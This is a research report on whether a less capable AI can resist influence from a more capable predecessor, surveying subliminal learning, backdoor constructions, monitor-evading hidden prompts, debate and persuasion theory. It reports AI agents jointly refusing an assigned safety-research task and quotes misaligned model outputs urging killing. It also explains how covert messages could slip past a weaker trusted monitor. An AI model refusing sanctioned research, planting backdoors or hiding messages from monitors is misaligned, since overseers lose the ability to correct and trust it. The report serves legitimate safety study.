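# Can a later AI system defend itself against influence from an earlier, more capable one?

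## The question and the situations in which it arises

Developers now train new artificial intelligence (AI) systems on text written by existing AI systems as well as by people. Existing systems also write much of the training software, and they exchange messages with new systems once those are in use. An existing system can influence a new one in any of these ways, and the existing system may well be the more capable of the two.

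In this report, the *earlier system* is the existing, more capable AI that is the source of the influence, and the *later system* is the newer, less capable one. The *capability gap* is the difference in their capability on the task in question. The question is whether the later system can keep its own judgement and values under this influence, and how much of the protection has to come from the people who build it.

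### Why the newer system may be the weaker one

A later AI system can be less capable than an earlier one for ordinary commercial reasons. A company that sells a large, expensive model usually sells a small, cheap one too, and the small one may come out months later. A developer with a fraction of the leaders' computing power will release new models that are weaker than the leaders' old ones.

Other developers may deliberately choose a weaker model. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Redwood Research argues that people who hand safety work over to AI should use systems only slightly more capable than the work requires. A less capable model is less likely to scheme (secretly work against its developers) and is easier to oversee on any given task. Similar reasoning supports using a *trusted monitor*, a weaker model that developers believe is not scheming, to check a stronger model's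 work. A developer who suspects that a line of models has picked up something unwanted could also train a new model from scratch on data that no earlier AI has touched. The new model would probably start out less capable than its predecessors because it would miss whatever their data could have taught it.

The question also arises when companies withhold their most capable models from release. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that both companies hold models far more powerful than those they have released, and that staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. If the companies do so, their next public models could be both later and weaker than a system they already use internally.

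One such system is Anthropic's "Model 2", which the company has no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The size of its lead over Anthropic's Mythos 5 depends on the measure. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 leads by only 1.5 points on a general capability index, about a month's progress. But on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mythos Preview, which came out before Mythos 5, scored 54.8% on the same test, so a newer model can score lower than an older one from the same company.

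### How a language model learns

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, to assign a probability to each word that might come next in a text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program runs through an enormous body of text, compares the model's prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more probable. The result is a *base model*. Two models built from the same base model start from the same weights, which affects what one can pass to the other.

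Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Anthropic says it pretrained Claude Opus 4.7 for language ability, then gave it substantial post-training to bring its behaviour into line with the company's written statement of values. Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things out and receives a reward for passing tests.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The student may get only the teacher's finished answers, or also its probabilities for every possible next word, which carry more information because they show which alternatives came close. Distillation is a common way to make a small, cheap model from a big, expensive one, so a weaker later system is often trained on the output of a stronger earlier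 one.

The same process also allows sabotage. *Data poisoning* means placing examples in the training data so that the trained model behaves as the poisoner wants. One possible result is a *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that appears only when a certain cue is present. For example, a model might review software carefully but approve any file containing one particular, harmless-looking comment. Testers who never tried that comment would see only careful reviews. NDTV reported in February 2026 that Anthropic expects such backdoors to be "especially difficult to catch".

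### Three routes of influence

*Training data* is the most direct route of influence. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes a common practice in which a company runs its model on problems whose answers a program can check, then adds the successful answers and their reasoning to the training data for later models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the document that accompanied that model's release, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among its training sources. Axios reported that Anthropic also uses Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily to generate data. If some of that data is used to train a later, smaller public model, an earlier and more capable system will have influenced that model.

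*Tools and code* influence the later system less visibly. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code in its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Such software can determine which data a new model is trained on, how it is scored on tests and what the people in charge read about it. A flaw that an earlier system leaves in this software can change the later system even if nothing in the training text looks suspicious.

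*Direct conversation* begins once the later system is running. In one experiment from *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent submits code with a known security weakness, and a second agent with the written policy and the test results decides whether to approve it. Across this and two similar review tasks, instructing the first agent to deceive the reviewer raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points, even though the reviewer had the documents and made the final decision. Part of that rise comes from the experiment's design, because an instructed agent could keep arguing after a rejection, while the comparison runs stopped at the reviewer's first decision.

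### Steering and inheritance

Influence along any of these routes may be *intended steering*, where a person or an AI selects the data, code or words for their effect on the receiver, or *unintended inheritance*, where useful material also passes on a trait without anyone planning it.

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic treats deliberate poisoning of a successor's data as a separate danger and leaves out the "natural poisoning" that occurs when a new model trains on a broad range of an old model's output. Anthropic accepts that such training often transfers the old model's tendencies, but leaves it out on the grounds that developers know about the effect and will probably allow for it.

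Deliberately poisoning a successor's training data is harder. To give a successor lasting goals of its own, Mythos Preview would have to supply enough examples to change the successor's motivations, make each example too subtle to prove tampering, and keep the visibly suspicious part of the data small enough that nobody investigates. Data for a narrow backdoor is much easier to make, but the code that assembles it must still get past automated monitoring. Anthropic found essentially no sign that Mythos Preview had such motives.

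Inheritance requires no motive, which is a reason to expect more of it. Forethought cites experiments in which a teacher model's intentions reached the student even after the experimenters had removed every case of the teacher acting on them. It takes these as evidence that values can pass to a student even when companies select synthetic data for correct answers. *Subliminal learning*, where a student takes on a teacher's trait from data that does not mention the trait, is a more extreme form of this. Forethought expects that developers can correct an easily noticed habit by training against it, but that broad attitudes and goals could be quite difficult to change quickly from one generation to the next.

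What counts as "engineered" influence on an AI is not sharply defined. thezvi points out that much of the internet already consists of attempts to sway whoever reads it, so such influence has to be recognised case by case. An episode at Anthropic is just as hard to classify. *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that researchers had set several agents to look for training data that would cause misalignment (an AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and that human reviewers would probably miss. One agent wrote in the group's shared notebook that it was uneasy about evading safety monitoring. The others followed, and all refused the task. A human supervisor took three days to notice the slow progress and find out why. Many people would approve of the agent's objection, but Anthropic called the episode worrying because the same pattern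 could do more harm on a larger scale.

### What would count as defence

"Defend itself" could mean several things, and a model may do well on one and badly on another. Three standards seem necessary.

The most demanding standard is *independence*, which requires the later system's values and judgements to stay as they would have been without the contact. Testing this means comparing the system with a counterpart that was not exposed to the influence. Experimenters can create one by training a second model on clean data or by running the same task without an adviser. In ordinary development such a counterpart rarely exists, so a developer may have no baseline for measuring a shift.

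*Detection* means that the later system notices an attempt to influence it. Inherited influence involves no such attempt, so detection can at most mean that the model, or somebody examining it, recognises that a trait came from elsewhere.

The remaining standard is *benefit*, meaning that the later system still gains from honest help. Without it, a model that ignored everyone would fully meet the other standards and be useless. Benefit also limits how much independence we can sensibly require, because good advice should change the later system's judgements. A defence has to prevent changes to the system's values, and changes of judgement that sound evidence would not have produced.

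*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the standards can diverge. It studies *vigilance*, a model's ability to use good advice and reject bad advice from another agent. The work was partly motivated by a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents drew one another into unauthorised actions. The researchers gave six current models three kinds of task: finding a safe download among malicious websites, picking the best deal from listings that included a scam, and choosing the one code change that repairs a security hole. Working alone, the models averaged between 67% and 74%. When a second model offered suggestions at every step, honest suggestions raised the average by about 20 percentage points, to 91%, while malicious ones lowered it by about 41 points.

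The experimenters also had each model score the suggested action from −1 (defeats the purpose of the task) to 1 (serves it perfectly). Every model's average score was below zero for malicious suggestions and above zero for honest ones. So the models benefited from help and could, on average, tell harmful suggestions from useful ones, but they still failed on independence. A low score for an action does not show that the model suspected the adviser, however, and there were only 24 tasks. Gaining little from honest advice did not reliably protect a model from malicious advice either. Claude Opus 4.8 gained just 3 points on average from honest suggestions, yet malicious ones lowered its score by 75 points in the website task.

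### What the model can do and what its developers must do

A model cannot choose which examples to learn from during pretraining, because every example adjusts its weights and its judgement is a product of that training. A finished model can review its training data, but the same data formed the judgement it uses to do so. Developers therefore have to provide the first defence against influence through training data. They can use a *data filter*, a rule or model that removes suspect examples before training, and they can keep *provenance*, a record of which person or system produced each piece of data or code.

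These measures are incomplete. Anthropic wrote in the April report that it runs a limited set of automatic filters over much of its training data and checks samples by hand. It expected to catch most attempts to insert flagrantly harmful examples or large amounts of suspicious material, but it rated the protection as weak, partly because someone could tamper with a small part of the data after the filters had run. The situation is similar for code. People and monitoring programs review changes before they take effect, and a later system can help with that only where its developers give it access and a reason to look.

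A model's own vigilance has the most scope in conversation, but developers can help there too. Robinson and colleagues built a program around the model that uses the model's estimates of how good each suggestion is to update a running assessment of the adviser, then decides whether the model should listen. This made effective use of information the model already had. Performance under malicious advice returned to about the unadvised level, and most of the gain from honest advice remained.

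### Four questions to ask of every study

Few experiments reproduce the whole situation, so it helps to compare them by which system is more capable, which is older, whether the influence is intended, and what information the receiving system has.

In the vigilance study, the adviser was GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. At least some of the models it advised were newer, as the question requires, and presumably stronger in general. GPT-5 had an advantage over them only because the experimenters gave it the correct solution to every task. The influence was intended, since the experimenters instructed GPT-5 to help or to mislead. The receiving models knew that the suggestions came from an outside adviser but did not know the adviser's aim.

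Smith and colleagues also instructed one agent to influence another, and gave both agents neutral descriptions of their roles. They paired many current models with reviewers of differing ability, so in some pairs the stronger model was the one being influenced. The design did not take the models' age into account.

The answers affect how relevant a result is. Age matters a great deal for training data and code, which have to exist before the later system does, and hardly at all for conversation. What the receiver knows matters because a warning is itself a defence, and a system facing inherited traits or a hidden backdoor will not usually get one. Relative strength matters because a model that resists an equal may still give way to a much stronger system, while there is little reason to expect one that fails against an equal to do better across a wide capability gap.

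## What mathematics says about a weaker party facing a stronger one

Relative strength is easier to isolate in a theorem than in an experiment. A mathematician can specify how much computing power each side has, what it sees and which secrets it keeps, then prove what the weaker side can achieve against every possible opponent. These theorems don't depend on the age of either system. Nearly all of them assume that the stronger side is trying to cheat, so they concern intended steering. A separate theorem on subliminal learning covers inheritance between models that start from the same weights.

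Many of the proofs depend on a *hardness assumption*, an unproved belief that no efficient program solves a certain problem. "Efficient" usually means that the program runs in *polynomial time*: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. AI systems overturned several well-known beliefs of this kind in 2026, so it matters which assumption each proof uses.

### Backdoors that no inspector can find

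*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The program does well on the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by altering a few insignificant digits. The company could then sell approvals to the bank's customers.

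Such a backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. The strength of this guarantee depends on the inspector's access. An inspector with *black-box* access can only submit inputs and read the answers, while one with *white-box* access can also see every weight. The paper gives a way to build an undetectable backdoor in each case.

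The black-box construction works on any model and uses digital signatures, the method by which a phone checks that an update really came from the manufacturer. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and nobody else can efficiently forge one. The idea of the proof is as follows:

1. The company adds a small signature checker to the model. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature.
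2. On ordinary inputs the signature is invalid, so the model gives its normal answer.
3. To use the backdoor, the company changes the signature part of an input to a valid signature. The checker then reverses the answer.
4. An inspector who found any input on which the altered and original models disagree would have forged a signature, which the hardness assumption rules out.

The assumption is that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An inspector who can read the weights might notice the checker but still cannot find an input that triggers the backdoor.

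Hiding the backdoor from white-box inspection is harder, and the proof covers only certain small networks. Their first layer is made of random numbers, and training adjusts only the layer after it. The company uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. It draws them from a distribution that looks like ordinary noise but has a regular spacing along one secret direction. Adding a secret vector to any input then flips the sign of every first-layer value, which reverses the network's final decision. To detect the tampering, an inspector must distinguish these numbers from true noise. This is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers. A second version, for another type of small network, assumes that it is hard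 to find a group of points, all connected to each other, hidden in a random graph (the *planted clique* problem).

Neither construction needs a capability gap. The company succeeds because it has a secret, and even an inspector with far more computing power would fail unless it could break the cryptography. A later system could therefore be vulnerable if an earlier one wrote its training software. In the white-box case, control of the random number generator was enough, and neither the later system nor its developers could detect the tampering by examining the weights.

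Further training might not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that anyone can rebuild a network so that the standard training procedure leaves it unchanged, though a developer would presumably notice that the model never learns. They leave open whether the white-box backdoors can survive further training. No comparable white-box proof covers a large language model trained in the usual way.

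An earlier system that supplies only training examples is less able to hide a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Here, the labels are the responses the model learns to give. The attacker wants the model to learn a rule for recognising a secret class of cues. If the examples are enough to teach the model that rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a working copy of the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the model cannot learn it either, so the backdoor fails. The argument does not assume that any computational problem is hard.

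Kaneko tested it on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the secret was a cryptographically hard key.

The theorem assumes the defender already has a representative set of inputs labelled by whether they trigger the backdoor, but in practice someone who has just received a suspicious model usually has no such examples. The theorem also does not cover attackers who craft the training inputs around a secret key, control the randomness or edit the weights directly.

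### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Suppose developers stop inspecting the strong model and instead block harmful requests with a filter that uses less computation. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no such filter can work. The filter in their main theorem can query the model during its own training, but once in use it has much less computing time than the model. They consider this limit realistic, since anyone with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter in place of the model.

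The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In the standard version, the solver must square a number again and again, keeping only the remainder after division by a very large number *n*. The person who made *n* by multiplying two primes can use them to jump to the answer. Everyone else, as far as anyone knows, has to do the squarings one after another. An attacker can use such a puzzle to hide a request:

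1. The attacker makes a puzzle that the strong model has time to solve and the filter does not, then encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's answer as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. The attacker takes a simple program that writes innocent prompts. Such a program makes random choices between words, and the attacker replaces its random bits with the disguised ones. If "can" and "could" are equally likely at some point, for example, the choice between them carries one bit.
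3. The result is a fluent, innocent-looking prompt. The filter cannot distinguish it from a real innocent prompt without solving the puzzle.
4. The strong model works out the bits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

One objection is that no ordinary model does step 4. Ball and colleagues construct one that does, and they admit that its behaviour is contrived. The theorem therefore rules out a filter that is safe for every model, but gives little indication of how often a filter would fail with a particular model. They reply that contrived attacks in cryptography have often become real ones, and that a filter designer who cannot see inside a model cannot rule out such a mechanism.

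If one-way functions exist and the model and the attacker share a secret key, the attack works against any polynomial-time filter, whether the filter is faster or slower than the model. A public-key version requires the assumption that public-key encryption is secure. With the shared-key version, two copies of a strong earlier system that shared a secret could exchange instructions in ordinary-looking text, and a weaker later system serving as a trusted monitor would see nothing wrong even if it read every message.

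Filters on the model's output can fail too. Ball and colleagues prove that a model can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. I put less weight on this result because its definition of harm is artificial. An output counts as harmful when it contains a hidden puzzle with a harmful solution, which only an imaginary judge with unlimited time can detect.

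A filter that rewrites prompts looks more promising because paraphrasing could scramble the hidden bits. The proof against such filters works only if the attacker has a hidden mark that survives the rewriting. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet make a mark that provably survives every meaning-preserving rewording.

### How a weak verifier can check a strong prover

The weaker side does much better when it can ask questions. For example, a person who cannot tell red from green can test a friend's claim that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The person hides the balls behind their back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, then shows them again and asks whether they moved. A friend who sees different colours can always answer correctly. If the colours were the same, the friend could only guess, and would answer correctly 20 times in a row about once in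 a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the person has good reason to believe the claim, even though they still cannot see the difference.

In an *interactive proof*, a weak *verifier* with a secret questions a strong, untrusted *prover*. In 1992 Shamir proved that a polynomial-time verifier can check any answer that a computer could find with a reasonable amount of memory, even if finding it takes exponentially long. His result doesn't assume that any problem is hard for the prover, which may have unlimited computing power. A capability gap of any size therefore doesn't by itself prevent the verifier from checking the prover's answers.

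However, the theorem applies only to tasks with an exact mathematical definition. Whether a contract is fair or a study is well designed depends on human judgement, which the mathematics represents as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without showing its workings. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the main theorems on interactive proofs are false for tasks that use an oracle. They recover much of the benefit by adding a second strong prover to argue against the first.

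For example, suppose this *debate* is about the total of a ledger with 1,048,576 payments. One debater claims to know the total, and the other disagrees. The first must state a subtotal for each half of the ledger, and the judge checks that the two add up to the claimed total. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is also wrong, and the second debater points to it. The first debater must then split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single payment, so the judge can settle the dispute by doing 20 small additions and looking up one entry.

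In the version with human judgement, the last step is a question to human raters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One debater leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in its method. The other debater disputes this, so raters judge the study, and the first debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. People have to judge only the disputed step, however long the review is.

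Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that debate can check any polynomial-time task in this way with a fixed number of human judgements, as long as small changes in those judgements have only a limited effect on the final answer. The honest debater needs only moderately more computing time than the task itself. The dishonest debater loses more often than not, even with unlimited computing time, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable. The proof does not assume that any computational problem is hard to solve.

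Debate does need an honest debater who can do the task, predict human judgements accurately and find the opponent's error. This may be hard to achieve, because a dishonest debater can sometimes quickly produce an argument whose flaw would take the honest one exponentially long to find. This is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid it by considering only tasks that people could in principle check by reading every step. If both debaters are copies of the same earlier system and share an unwanted trait, neither may have any reason to expose it. Debate experiments can test whether real models argue as the theory requires.

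Such doubts led Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, to look for ways to check a single prover on tasks that involve an oracle. No method can work for all such tasks, because a result may depend on all of the oracle's answers, and the verifier would then have to check each one. Chen and colleagues therefore consider *robust* tasks, whose outcome stays the same if a small fraction of the answers change.

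If a decision uses 10,000 human judgements and changing up to 1% of them would not affect it, a cheating prover must falsify more than 100 to change the outcome. A verifier who checks 500 at random will then find a false one more than 99% of the time. The full method must also stop the prover from cheating in the calculations between judgements or changing its answers later, so the prover first commits to a compact summary of all the questions and answers. Some of these protocols are secure even against a prover with unlimited computing power, while others require less work from the verifier but are secure only against polynomial-time provers.

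### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The starting point is an old trick for using an unreliable calculator. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find 17 + 25, a user picks a random number, say 61, and asks the program for 17 + 61, which gives 78, and for 25 − 61, which gives 64 because the program wraps around at 100. The user then asks for 78 + 64 and gets 42, the right answer. The random number cancels out, and the program answers three scrambled questions instead of the original one. All three answers are correct about 61% of the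 time, so the most common result over many repetitions with new random numbers is almost certainly right.

This trick is not enough by itself, because a saboteur would choose where to put the errors. Goldwasser and colleagues adapt it to models that predict a number, when the true answer is close to a *linear* function, one that rises or falls in fixed proportion to each input. To check the model's answer at a suspicious point, the defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with it. Each looks like any other random input on its own, so an accurate model will probably be right about both. The defender extends the line through those two answers to estimate the answer at the suspicious point, then repeats this with new pairs and takes the median estimate. This requires no new training data or access to the weights. Another method in the paper produces an entire clean model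 when the truth has a different simple form, such as a shallow decision tree.

The guarantee resembles the standard of independence. The cleaned answers are nearly the same whichever accurate model the defender starts from, so the attacker's choice of model hardly affects them. The proofs need no hardness assumption and assume nothing about the model except good average accuracy, which the defender can test on a sample. Security depends instead on the true answers having the simple form that the method exploits. That may hold for some pricing or screening tasks, but I know of no reason to expect it of a language model's values or its judgement on open questions. The paper presents the results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could one day protect real models.

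### The prosecutor and the judge

A stronger party can also influence a weaker one without lying or hiding anything. Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced the standard model of this, *Bayesian persuasion*, in 2011. In the model, a sender with extra information commits to a rule for what to reveal, and a receiver who knows the odds then acts in their own interest (Dughmi and Xu, 2015, *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*).

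In the best-known example, the sender is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The receiver is a judge who wants to be right and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. With no further evidence, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time.

The prosecutor now designs an investigation and must report the result truthfully. The prosecutor's best design gives the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people get that result. The judge knows how the investigation was designed, sees that these defendants are equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and convicts all 60. The other 40, all innocent, go free. The judge has convicted 60% of defendants when only 30% are guilty, and has again judged 70% correctly, 30 of them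 guilty and 40 innocent.

So the prosecutor gets the verdicts they want, and the judge is no better or worse off, although a full investigation would have made every verdict correct. By the standards for defence, the judge avoids harm but gets no benefit from a very well-informed adviser.

The judge is protected by the model's assumptions. The judge knows the true share of guilty defendants and how the investigation works, and combines the two correctly, and the prosecutor cannot secretly change the design. If the prosecutor could secretly make the investigation return "guilty" for everybody, a judge who still believed in the old design would convict all 100 defendants and be right about 30. An AI system taking advice from a stronger one may be in this position, since it often cannot know how the adviser chose what to mention.

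Economists and computer scientists have also studied receivers who do not reason perfectly. In *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (2022), the receiver's choices contain random noise, and in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024), the receiver may take any action close to the best one. In the courtroom example, random mistakes after a "guilty" result would not make the judge's verdicts less accurate on average, because either verdict is right half the time, but the prosecutor would win fewer convictions. The danger for a receiver who reasons imperfectly is consistently misjudging how reliable the evidence is.

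A judge can also gain by committing to a strict rule. Suppose the judge announces in advance that they will convict only if guilt is at least 60% likely. The prosecutor's best investigation then returns "guilty" for just two in seven innocent defendants. The judge convicts 50 people out of 100 and decides 80 of the 100 cases correctly. A stricter threshold would force the prosecutor to reveal still more. The judge doesn't need extra intelligence to do this, but must be able to set a rule and keep to it.

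### Whether the algorithms found in 2026 change the results

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the most famous assumption to be disproved that year. The hypothesis was that every method of solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, *n*. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of simple logical conditions. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly 2 to the power of *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*).

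This eventually grows more slowly than any exponential, but still much faster than any polynomial. The proofs on backdoors and on filters with secret or public keys assume only that no polynomial-time attack exists, so the refutation doesn't affect them. The other filter theorem depends on whether anyone can shorten the repeated squaring. One way would be to factor *n* into its two primes, but mathematicians already had much faster factoring methods than the new algorithm would provide. They also had faster methods for planted clique.

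The new algorithm has no practical use either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than the about 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

A proof that P equals NP would mean that whenever a computer can check a solution efficiently, it can also find one efficiently. One-way functions would then not exist, and every hardness assumption behind the attacks above would fail. The question was still open in November, when Fortnow wrote Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that none of the 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released in one night in October brought an answer closer.

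Two other assumptions disproved in October concerned whether certain problems with polynomial-time solutions have slightly faster ones. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains both assumptions. None of the theorems here uses either one.

*A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) presented an algorithm that, if correct, would let a quantum computer solve the lattice problems behind the first white-box backdoor. Other cryptographers soon objected, and the notes to the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* describe the attack as apparently "busted". Simon has since revised the paper, but the critics have not withdrawn their objection.

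| Result | Hardness assumption | Effect of the 2026 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor hidden from black-box inspection | One-way functions exist | None |
| Backdoor hidden from white-box inspection | Lattice problems are hard or, in another version, planted clique is | None, unless Simon's disputed quantum algorithm works |
| Prompts that pass a weaker filter | Nobody can shorten repeated squaring | None |
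| Prompts that pass any efficient filter | One-way functions exist, or public-key encryption is secure | None |
| Poisoned labels cannot hide a backdoor's rule | None | None |
| Debate | None | None |
| Checking a single prover on robust tasks | None for some protocols, cryptographic for others | None |
| Removing a backdoor without finding it | None, but the truth must have a simple form | None |
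| Bayesian persuasion | None, but the judge must know the odds and the design | None |

### Why the weaker side wins in some settings and loses in others

The size of the capability gap explains little of the difference between these results. A verifier can check claims from a prover with unlimited computing power, while an inspector can miss a backdoor planted by a weaker attacker.

Who sets the format matters more. In the test with the coloured balls, the weaker person makes the secret random choices, but in the white-box backdoor the company makes them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer could supply the random numbers instead and demand a proof that the company followed the agreed training method. Several servers could also generate the numbers together, which is safe as long as at least one is honest. This works when the customer is buying only computing power, but it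 is much harder to apply when the customer also relies on the company to decide how to train the model.

The weaker side also needs a claim that it can break into parts and check. It can look up the entries in a ledger, and it can exploit the structure of a linear function. The claim "this model has good values" has no such entries or structure, and a debate about it would help only if the debate reduced it to questions that the judge could answer reliably.

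A second strong party lets the judge check more claims, because it can search for errors the judge would miss. It must be capable enough to find an error and have a reason to report it, so a model from another developer would probably be a better opponent than a second copy of the same earlier system.

During training, the later system's developers can generate the random numbers themselves, ask the earlier system for work in a form they can check, and have an unrelated model look for mistakes. Once in use, the later system can do some of this itself, for example by deciding, before it hears an adviser's case, what evidence it will require.

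## Experiments on traits passed on through training data

Most of those theorems assume an opponent who is trying to cheat. But a new model trained on an older one's output can pick up traits from it even when nobody is trying to pass them on. Researchers have tested this both with data in which no reader could find the trait and with data that describes it openly.

### Owls in number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, asked whether a model could pass on a taste in animals through lists of numbers. The main experiment has five steps:

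1. The researchers give a copy of an existing model a trait. For example, they put an instruction at the start of every conversation telling it that it loves owls. This copy is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, with output such as "285, 574, 384".
3. A program discards every answer that breaks a strict format, so that only numbers and punctuation remain.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. This copy is the student.
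5. They ask the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

A student model trained on numbers from its teacher named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student whose teacher had no favourite gave the same answer 12% of the time. Both students had the same training on the same kind of data, so the first student's numbers must have carried something specific to the teacher with the preference.

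Cloud and colleagues told readers of a forum version of the study that the effect also appeared when the teacher got its preference through fine-tuning. One reader who repeated the owl experiment found that the student also named the owl as its *least* favourite animal about 1% of the time, while the original model almost never did. Part of the effect may therefore be that the student is more likely to produce the word "owl".

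That explanation does not fit the next result, because the trait was misalignment, which no single word could account for. The researchers made a teacher misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code, which tends to change a model's behaviour well beyond programming. They then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from the teacher's lists. The student still became more likely to give harmful answers. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* quotes two of these answers. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, a student proposed to end suffering by "eliminating humanity". When a user complained about their husband, the student recommended killing him.

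Companies rarely train models on lists of random numbers, so Cloud and colleagues also used more realistic data. A teacher model's preference for an animal passed to its student through computer code. In another experiment, a misaligned teacher solved mathematics problems step by step, and the researchers kept only solutions with the right answer and harmless-looking reasoning. A student trained on these solutions became misaligned, while students trained on the reasoning of aligned teachers did not. This method resembles the common practice of adding a model's successful answers to the training data of later models.

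### Whether the filters missed something

In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suggested that the filters might have let through meaningful references to the trait. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which ones were associated with a trait. The researchers had also tried to find the traits in the data by asking language models, with and without labelled examples, and by reading many of the lists themselves, but neither method worked reliably.

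Experiments with different students give better evidence against a veiled reference to owls in the numbers. Numbers written by a teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on the same model, but not one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which should have been able to learn from such a reference too. Transfer between different GPT models was also unreliable. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved weights.

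Cloud found this somewhat reassuring, and told Brodsky in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* that developers need to worry about the effect in only a limited number of settings. But one of those settings is quite ordinary, since it arises when a company builds several assistants from one base model and trains the newer ones on output from the older ones.

The version published in *Nature* in April 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, loosened the condition. The 2025 summary required teacher and student to share a base model, while the wording in the *Nature* abstract is "same (or behaviourally matched) base models". In 2025 Cloud and colleagues called for safety tests that probe more deeply than behaviour. In *Nature* they add that testers may need to examine where models and training data came from and how developers made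 them. The text quoted by Live Science includes a warning that a model misaligned at any point in its development could pass the misalignment on to "later versions of the model".

### Skills, backdoors and cheating at chess

A taste for owls is a small adjustment to something the model can already express. Cloud and colleagues could not transfer "wealth seeking behavior", and one of them guessed in the forum discussion that a long password would probably not transfer either. In October 2026, three members of the original team and a new colleague published *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), which tested harder traits. They tried to transfer skill at counting how often a letter occurs in a list of words, which their student could already do, but only weakly.

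The original model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6, got 27% of these questions right. After fine-tuning, the teacher got 95%. The teacher then answered everyday requests, and the researchers kept 11,000 exchanges in which neither the request nor the answer mentioned counting or spelling. A student trained on these answers got 60% right. In a more standard training set-up, the student reached only 44%, but a student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests stayed at 27%. The teacher was much better at the task than the student, a capability gap that the owl study lacked.

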